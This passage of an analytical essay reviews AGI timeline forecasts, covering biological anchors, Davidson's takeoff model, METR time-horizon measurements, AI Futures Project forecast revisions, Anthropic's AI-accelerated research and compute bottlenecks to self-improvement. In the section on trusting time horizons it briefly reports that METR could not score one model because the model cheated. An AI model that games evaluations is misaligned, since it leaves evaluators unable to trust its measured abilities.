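His other premise, that growth in initial training had stalled, looks weaker because Li's results suggest that GPT-5.5 is a much larger model than the GPT-5 versions just before it. Ord may have been right about how poorly one method scaled and still wrong about the pace of AI, because developers had other ways to improve their models.

### The brain as a yardstick

One argument for taking the brain's size seriously is that the brain is the only working example of general intelligence. It evolved over hundreds of millions of years, under pressure to stay small because brains use a lot of energy. Where people can compare natural and artificial designs directly, the natural one tends to be more efficient. On this view, Cotra's tenfold allowance is modest, and current models seem capable because tests reward knowledge and practised skills. They would do worse at work that requires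 learning something new. A larger model learns more from each example, so AGI may need far more parameters than a model needs to score well on tests.

Daniel Kokotajlo answered this sort of argument by comparing brains with birds. People could build aeroplanes once engines had enough power for their weight, without fully understanding how birds fly or matching their intricacy and efficiency. Early planes couldn't land on a branch or heal a damaged wing, but they could carry a person. If AI is similar, the brain shows how much computation is enough, and engineers with plenty of compute can reach the same abilities with a cruder design that may be smaller.

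One reader objected that Cotra's model already allows for this. The reader argued that evolution selected birds for many traits besides power for weight, and brains for many besides thinking, yet its designs still tend to be about ten times better than human ones on whichever single measure people pick. Kokotajlo noted a limit to the analogy. An inefficient plane burns more fuel, but a model that learns inefficiently needs more training compute, which is what forecasters are trying to estimate. AI could therefore do without the brain's efficiency in the long run, but it would need some of it to arrive soon.

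Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks models and brains should be compared by size multiplied by training time rather than by size alone, because a model half as large can train for twice as long and end up about as capable. He therefore compares a model's training compute with all the computation a brain does while growing up, which he put at about 10²³ FLOP, from 10¹⁴ operations a second for 30 years. GPT-3 used three times as much, but Cannell judged it equivalent to at most a tenth of a brain, roughly the parts that handle language, so the brain was still at least ten times more efficient.

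After GPT-4 came out, Cannell called it a "proto-AGI" that knew more than any person but was worse than experts at getting things done. He thought developers probably had enough compute for AGI if they could find better software. His comparison explains why such small models can do so much. It also implies that the brain's efficiency, which he thinks is close to the practical limit, matters more than its size. But he still thinks size matters, because he expects larger models to learn new things faster.

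Steven Byrnes thinks the brain uses a different kind of learning algorithm from language models, and that a machine running something similar would need far less compute than developers use now. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. At the 2025 price in Cotra's template, that much computation costs $2.5 million. If Byrnes is right, hundreds of companies could already afford to train AGI and lack only the algorithm.

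Cotra argues that if AGI needed little compute, someone would have built it already. This argument has less force under Byrnes's view, because being able to afford the compute doesn't help a company that doesn't know what to build. But Byrnes's view gives forecasters almost nothing to measure, since falling costs and larger training runs are little help in predicting when someone will work out how to build AGI.

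### Anchors already passed

Developers have already trained models with more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that Claude 3 Opus, whose training compute was similar to GPT-4's, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16 lifetimes at Carlsmith's central figure. Grok 4 took about 500 lifetimes. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range (10²⁶ FLOP per lifetime), Grok 4's training took five lifetimes.

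None of these runs produced AGI, so matching the brain's computation isn't enough with current methods. This counts against the view, which Kurzweil held, that AGI would arrive as soon as computers caught up with the brain. It doesn't count against Byrnes, who would expect the wrong algorithm to waste most of the compute, and Cannell can say that the software still needs work. The result is also what we would see if AGI takes much more compute, as most of Cotra's anchors imply.

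Cotra's own lifetime anchor has a higher median, 10²⁸ FLOP, and whether developers have also passed it depends on how fast methods have improved since 2020. If methods improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training run passed it easily. If they improved 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the run only just passed it. At the rate in Cotra's template, the run fell short by a factor of about four.

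Discarding the lifetime anchor, which has a 5% weight, would raise each of the other weights by about a twentieth and barely change the forecast. The short-horizon anchor, which has a 20% weight, will be a more informative test. If effective compute keeps growing as it has, the largest training runs will reach that anchor's median around 2027. If that happens without AGI, a forecaster using Cotra's weights would have to move about 15 percentage points of probability to higher compute requirements, 5 from the lifetime anchor and 10 from the short-horizon anchor.

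## Setting the requirement from what current models can do

A forecaster can also start from what current models can do and estimate how much additional effective compute AGI would need. Cotra moved partly towards this approach in 2022. She had found estimates of the brain's computation little help in predicting what the next few models would be able to do, and was left asking how well a mouse could program if people had spent thousands of years breeding mice to write code.

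### Cotra's lower bar

In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough. If AI researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, an AI that made their field progress ten times faster would cut that to one year.

The lower bar affected two terms in her formula. A model that does one field's work can presumably be smaller than one that does every field's, and it may be able to train on shorter tasks. A coding model has huge amounts of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program shows up in the program itself, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and lab work behind it. Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills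 as efficiently as people do. She still saw no evidence that developers could train that ability with little compute, but she now thought it could come later, after less flexible coding models had sped up AI research.

She therefore put significant weight on a requirement close to that of a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model's horizon is about one second, while the middle of her short-horizon band was 32 seconds. That difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude moves the forecast about four years earlier at the growth rates in her best guess. Her nearly tenfold correction to the 2020 figure for compute per dollar moves it another two and a half to three years earlier.

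Her chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her median moved from about 2050 to 2040. The odds had tripled, which implies that she considered what she had learned since 2020 three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Most of the revision came from reconsidering what the AI would have to do, and little came from news about AI. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted, and larger models had kept improving, as she had expected.

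Cotra gave a 60% chance by 2050, so her yearly probability dropped from nearly four percentage points just before 2040 to one point after it. A reader found such a sharp drop hard to believe. Cotra replied that developers were raising their spending quickly from a low base, and would find it hard to keep up that growth once they were spending tens of billions of dollars on training, perhaps in the 2040s or 2050s. OpenAI's compute budget is already in that range. Only part of it is for training, but the slowdown could still come much earlier than she expected.

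### Davidson's gap

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a model in which AI speeds up its own development. Like Cotra's model, it includes a compute requirement. Davidson put this at 10³⁶ FLOP, using 2022 methods, for an AI that could do all the tasks people were paid for in 2020. That is between the medians of Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors.

Davidson added a second number, the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of those tasks and one that can do all of them. He weighted tasks by what people earned from doing them. An AI counts as able to do a task if organisations would profit from giving it the task and could make the necessary changes within a year. His central estimate of the gap was four orders of magnitude, based on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour varies with brain size. He estimated another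 two orders of magnitude between an AI that can do 1% of tasks and one that can do 20%.

An AI partway across this gap can already do some of the research. This gives researchers more time for the remaining tasks, so better methods arrive sooner and the next AI does more of the work. The forecasting model also assumes that investors raise spending as fast as they can once they realise how much AI could earn.

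The strength of the research feedback depends on how much progress extra effort produces. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research effort yields 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of its efficiency lets developers run twice as many AI researchers, who then produce more than one further doubling. If the figure were below 1, each round would add less than the last and the feedback would fade. This reasoning assumes that the AI researchers don't need more chips for their experiments.

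### Two corrections that overlap

John Crox re-ran Davidson's model in 2025. He raised the annual growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's data on compute and algorithms, and cut the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Scott Alexander's later summary of Crox's comparison gives the growth rates as 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
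|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and the lower requirement alone by about eight. Together they bring it forward by about 11, less than the sum, because each shortens the wait by a proportion of its length. The original wait is 18 years, counting from 2022, the model's first year. Faster growth reduces it to about 13 years, or 72% of the original, and the lower requirement reduces it to ten, or 56%. Taking 56% of 72% of 18 years leaves just over seven, which gives early 2029, close to Crox's result. The lower requirement saves fewer years when growth is faster, because developers would have taken less time to cover the 3.7 orders of magnitude it removes.

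Faster growth made less difference than you would expect from the new figure. Growth of 12-fold a year adds orders of magnitude 2.7 times as fast as growth of 2.5-fold, enough to cut an 18-year wait to less than seven years. But Crox entered cautious versions of the new rates. The change presumably also had less effect because the original model already assumed that growth would speed up as AI became more useful.

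The lower requirement depends on a guess about late-2024 AI models. Crox judged that models such as OpenAI's o1 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that training them with 2022 methods would have taken roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson's curve relating effective compute to automation then gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP for automating all of these tasks. The evidence for the 2.5% figure was thin. It included a METR test in which models matched people who had about four hours for an AI research problem, and interviews in which researchers disagreed about how soon AI would do much of their work.

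Crox also tried other values. If models could already do 10% of research tasks and the gap from 1% to 100% was 4.5 orders of magnitude instead of six, AI could do everything by the end of 2026. If they could do only 1% and the gap was eight orders of magnitude, full automation would come in about 2036. The first date has almost arrived, and AI still can't do everything. But Crox's central scenario was too slow in one respect, because it had AI barely speeding up overall progress in 2026 and 2027.

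### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR proposed measuring the length of the tasks AI can finish instead. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people took, and used it to find the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeded half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

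The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, released a model based on these measurements on the last day of 2025. It fits a relationship between time horizon and effective compute. The forecaster chooses the time horizon at which AI would reach the group's Automated Coder milestone, and the fitted relationship converts that horizon into the effective compute required. This replaces Cotra's brain-based requirement. The model then projects when effective compute will reach that level, including the effect of AI on research.

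The choice of horizon is mostly guesswork. The group later acknowledged that it didn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of extra effective compute. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may take less, and the forecast date would be much earlier if they took much less.

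### From AI 2027 to November 2026

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group first moved its forecasts later, then much earlier. The table gives the median dates forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
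| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

By December 2025, Lifland's forecast had lengthened by at least two years. Two years is a minimum because his earlier forecast was for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder in the later one. One reason for the longer forecast was that the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at the start of the scenario.

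The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April revision mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had improved its test, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend of the previous two years. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

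If the horizon grows at a steady rate, these two changes explain nearly all of Kokotajlo's revision. Faster doubling shortens the wait from just under four years to just under three. Growing the horizon from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so requiring only one year saves another six months. The second change came from one forecaster's impression of one model, and he couldn't have determined from METR's data which horizon to choose.

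By August the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so in the simple version of the method they subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

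The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the results from time horizons, uplift and revenue agreed, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The uplift was very uncertain. A METR study had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4.

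#### Inside Anthropic

The largest revision was caused by METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

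Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have interpreted the trend as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Scores for unreleased models ruled out that interpretation.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI had progressed about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Kokotajlo's August settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AGI, as they define it, will arrive before 2028.

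A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste, its judgement about which ideas to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027, and self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. None of these estimates allows for AI speeding up progress further.

When the group kept only the runs of its own model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up for May. The February date deserves little weight because the model gave the observed speed-up such a low probability that it may be wrong. The group discusses why it might be. Several of the simpler methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks.

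METR's figure implies that Anthropic's effective compute is growing 1.9 times as fast as before, measured in orders of magnitude, if index scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, as the group's model assumes. If it previously grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, the recent rate for the industry, it now grows by 1.96. If physical compute still contributes 0.56 of that, better methods would have to supply the other 1.4, which means that the compute needed for a given capability falls 25-fold a year instead of threefold. METR's confidence interval puts this annual fall between about tenfold and about 200-fold. At 1.96 orders of magnitude a year, cutting the compute requirement for AGI tenfold brings its arrival forward by only six months.

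Outsiders can't check much of this. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including most of the evidence METR found convincing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research, but says it is hard to tell by how much. Cotra, who now works at METR, called for far more concrete evidence.

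Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. These estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls. The pace of progress had less than doubled, so either employees overestimate how much the model helps them or something besides their own work limits the pace.

The reaction surprised Zvi more than the finding did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anyone who had believed that figure had little reason to revise their forecast in November. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

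### How far to trust the time horizon

METR also updated its time horizons in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings beyond 27 hours. At that pace, AI would reach it in just under two years, around autumn 2028.

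After an earlier METR update showed faster growth, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and developers could no longer scale it up so cheaply. That slowdown hasn't appeared, but there is still a year left for it to happen.

Individual measurements are rough because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. In January 2026, METR expanded its test to 228 tasks, including 31 rated at eight hours or more for people. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, the confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours, so Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR could give no robust figure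 for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The longer tasks in METR's November update ease the shortage but are no more like ordinary work.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human completion times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often be faster, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace 27 hours of that employee's work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative group. He also argues that the tasks are easier than real ones because a program can score them automatically, they involve no other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers.

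That seems too strong, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* found a much shorter horizon but similar growth when it estimated how often agents complete the company's own research tasks.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents' 50% horizon on this work was therefore around two hours, about a twelfth of METR's figure. In both months the success rate fell by 10 or 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If that pattern held for longer tasks, October's agents would succeed at about 24% of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, roughly the same rate as March's agents on tasks lasting two to four hours. The horizon would then have doubled twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months.

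If the horizon for real work stays at a twelfth of METR's, it will reach any given length about 13 months after METR's does. That would move the date when it reaches a working year from autumn 2028 to late 2029. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. At 80% reliability, the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but a company that wants to replace its researchers will care more about the horizon at 80% reliability than at 50%.

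The time horizon may also leave out the abilities that will take longest to develop. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, and a program can't check whether a research direction is a good choice. A forecast based on coding tasks therefore needs a separate argument that research judgement will keep up with coding ability. The AI Futures Project has tried to supply one by extrapolating research taste, but the Anthropic data that prompted the extrapolation mostly measure work that is easy to score.

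### How recent forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project regularly compares events with *AI 2027*. In August 2026 it judged that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The section on early 2026, about AI automating coding, had matched events well. The section on mid-2026 had matched less closely, because China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring compute a high priority. By November the group no longer thought AI research was behind schedule. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario.

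Other close observers had also expected less. According to Zvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

These comparisons are about the pace of progress and don't test the step from a benchmark score or a time horizon to AGI. A forecaster could have predicted every score correctly and still been wrong about how high scores must go before AI can do a researcher's job.

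## When something other than training compute sets the date

Most of the forecasts described so far assume that developers will build AGI soon after they have enough effective compute. If AGI also needs another ingredient, such as a new idea or a kind of data nobody has collected, it arrives only once both the compute and that ingredient are available. Cheaper training then brings AGI sooner only if compute would have come last. The table shows what happens to the arrival date if a new method makes enough compute affordable in 2033 instead of 2035.

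| Other ingredient ready | AGI without the new method | AGI with it | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2035 | 2033 | 2 |
| 2034 | 2035 | 2034 | 1 |
| 2040 | 2040 | 2040 | 0 |

A forecaster rarely knows which row applies. Someone who gives a 60% chance that compute comes last by a wide margin, and a 40% chance that something else does, should expect the two-year saving to bring AGI forward by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 years on average.

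A second requirement makes the forecast later. Suppose developers have a 50% chance of having enough compute by 2035 and a 50% chance of meeting the second requirement by then. If the two are independent, the chance of meeting both is only 25%. They probably aren't independent, because the money that buys chips also pays for researchers and data, so the chance of meeting both should be between 25% and 50%.

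### Missing ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Cotra's method leaves out what matters most. He makes the case through imaginary conversations with forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain's 10¹³ operations a second. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but AGI hadn't arrived by 2010.

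Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available compute. They can use the brain to estimate how much compute evolution needed, but evolution's methods were very different from an engineer's. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He thought that comparing computation was just as useless, and seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

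Cotra did allow for growing knowledge, by having the compute requirement halve every few years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to the past. If the requirement halves every two to three years, researchers could have matched GPT-2 without the transformer by using about twice as much compute. They could also have reached professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found this hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on the transformer. The older design they tested needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as the transformer, even in models far smaller than GPT-2.

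He also doubted that the methods of 2020 could produce AGI, however large the model. He suspected that a brain-sized GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. If he was right, Cotra's figure isn't an upper limit on the compute AGI needs.

Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did. He argued that knowledge accumulates, researchers look for the cheapest method that works, and three decades is long enough for them to find a very different one. He guessed that if existing methods turned out to be good enough, AGI would come before about 2040, since by then people would otherwise have found something better. In the dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how an estimate can be both uninformative and too high. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection is partly fair, but he makes the two claims on separate grounds. He thinks the biological method provides very little information about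 dates, and his own view of AI leads him to think Cotra's dates are too late.

He treats a new idea as another route to AGI, whereas in the table above every route needs one. With two routes, AGI arrives on the earlier of the two dates. If existing methods would produce it in 2050 and a new idea would produce it in 2040, getting there three years sooner with existing methods doesn't change the arrival date. So a forecaster who says that AGI needs new ideas should also say whether it is impossible without them or would only take more compute.

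In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses critics had found in Cotra's report but still finds its method useful for setting rough limits on when AGI might arrive. That defence works only if existing AI methods would eventually succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted.

Yudkowsky had also invoked Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put AGI 30 years away, as Cotra roughly had. Karnofsky answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparisons with earlier forecasts do little to undermine Cotra's report. The law loosely fits Yudkowsky's own examples. Moravec's forecast put the date 22 years away, and Kurzweil, writing in 2001, expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain 22 years later. Forecasters have since stopped following the law. Cotra's 2022 median was 18 years away, and the AI Futures Project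 now expects superhuman AI researchers next year.

The best models are now far more capable than GPT-4, but developers also added reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning, so nobody has cleanly tested whether a plain GPT would have levelled off. Yudkowsky's example of a possible advance was the mixture of experts, which he didn't expect to succeed. Most of the largest models with public designs now use it. Astral Codex Ten counts none of these changes as the kind of break Yudkowsky predicted. So far, new ideas have mostly let developers get more from the same compute, and a forecaster can count them as algorithmic progress.

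### Running out of text

Epoch AI predicted in 2022 that developers would use up high-quality public text before 2026. In 2024 it estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a similar answer. A compute-optimal model would need the entire estimated supply of 300 trillion tokens at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 50 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that level around the start of 2028. Cotra's brain-sized model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, 20 times the estimated supply. Someone who thinks AGI requires a model that large, trained on that much human writing, has more reason to worry about a shortage of text than a shortage of chips.

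DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 32 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as GPT-3 was trained on but about a tenth of the estimated supply. To keep improving their models, developers also filter text more carefully, buy specialised data and use models to write some of their training text. In reinforcement learning, much of the training material comes from a model's own attempts at problems. Progress hasn't visibly slowed as developers approach the limit, since the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose faster after August 2025 than before.

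These substitutes work less well where a program can't check the answer. To learn whether a research plan was good, someone may have to carry it out. Developers could therefore have plenty of training material for mathematics but too little for managing a laboratory. Buying more chips would help only if developers could also simulate the work or find a quicker way to judge it.

### Learning on the job

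A new employee can pick up a company's habits in a few weeks, from very few examples. Researchers call this ability sample efficiency, and language models have much less of it. A deployed model's parameters also normally stay fixed while it works, so it can use new information only from its current input or from notes it can look up.

Yudkowsky recalls that in 1999 he expected an AGI to learn while it was thinking, with no separate training phase. If AGI has to do that and current methods can't produce the ability, more training compute may only produce a system that knows more but still can't learn as it thinks. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a reply to Astral Codex Ten, sees a similar weakness in reinforcement learning, arguing that it learns inefficiently and that this is partly why it has produced more uneven and less general abilities than people expected.

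More compute can make models somewhat more sample-efficient, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. A developer can also make millions of copies of a model once it has learned something, however slowly, whereas every person has to learn separately. Neither advantage helps much with knowledge that exists only inside one workplace.

OpenAI's internal results may show the effect of poor learning on the job. Its agents' time horizon on the company's own research tasks was about a twelfth of the best public models' horizon on METR's tasks, for which the human completion times came from people without inside knowledge. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, though, and the horizon at OpenAI still grew quickly. Poor learning on the job may delay automation by a year or so without stopping it.

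### Does the forecast only restate Moore's law?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, would continue. If it does, developers can eventually afford even absurdly wasteful methods, such as simulating evolution.

Cotra's model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computers never improve again. The chance rises to 52% if computation becomes about 860 times cheaper, and to 78% with the full improvement she assumed. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for more than half of the 78%.

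Falling compute prices matter much less in the near term. In Cotra's template, they provide 29% of the growth in effective compute before spending reaches its cap. At recent rates they provide only about 17%, and most of the rest comes from higher spending and better methods. So nostalgebraist was right about the forecast for 2100, but the probability for the next decade depends mainly on other assumptions.

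Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and can still be useful. The comparison is a little unfair to nostalgebraist, because Moore's law is far more likely to end this century than a catastrophic meteor is to hit. His wider complaint was that an elaborate model could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number that mattered was the one for algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist mentioned almost in passing.

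### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to find better training methods. They try a change on a small model, then on larger ones, because a change that helps at one size may fail at another. Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice on model size, for instance, came partly from runs that were too small. If progress depends on large experiments, a company can be short of compute even when it has more than enough for the final training run.

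How serious this is depends on whether more researchers, human or AI, can make up for fewer experiments. They might design each experiment better, or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the possibilities with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = [γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1) / σ

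K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At an elasticity of 2, a company responds to a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute by using 2% more compute per worker. The table shows what happens to research effort if a company adds AI researchers but no research compute, when compute and labour have equal weight.

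| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is above 1, a large enough workforce can make up for almost any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers the company adds.

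To estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From these changes they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could replace compute quite easily.

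They then assumed that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so they measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

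The data can't show which version is right. The employee counts include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, but Epoch AI found that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute that year. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same from year to year, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a fixed ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

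In the second version, more efficient training might not remove the bottleneck. Suppose a company has ten times as much compute for experiments as for its largest training run, so it can run ten full-size experiments. A method that doubles training efficiency would improve the final model, but the company could still run only ten full-size experiments. It could run more by making the final model smaller, though companies have usually preferred a better model. Learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones would also help, and AI might become better at that than people are.

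Two theoretical papers leave open whether bottlenecks would slow AI that improves itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of labour, data and several kinds of compute to a model of this feedback, and explains how each could weaken it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concentrates on research tasks that only humans can do. It acknowledges that experimental compute could hold back progress but leaves it out of the model. The feedback in Davidson's forecast also depends on whether such bottlenecks would slow progress.

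METR's study of Anthropic allows a rough check of the elasticity. Employees thought AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's figures imply that it sped up progress only about 1.7-fold. With equal weights and no extra research compute, the formula gives a 5.3-fold increase in effort at an elasticity of 2.58 and a 1.8-fold one at 0.5. The lower elasticity fits much better, which suggests that compute was limiting the researchers.

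The fit is weak evidence, though. Employees may have overestimated their productivity, and a larger workforce can duplicate its own work even when compute is plentiful. Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were between 1.3 and 3 times its historical rate. The top of that range would be consistent with a higher elasticity.

### Chinese developers under chip controls

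In July 2026, developers who had trouble getting chips because of American export controls seemed to manage well without them. Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled by it?*, reports that Moonshot AI's new model matched its leading American rivals and sometimes beat them. Demand for it was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and suspended new subscriptions within two days.

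But Moonshot hadn't been cut off from American chips. It rents computing power and prefers overseas providers, which can offer Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can't import. According to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the White House accused the company of using Nvidia chips improperly and of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

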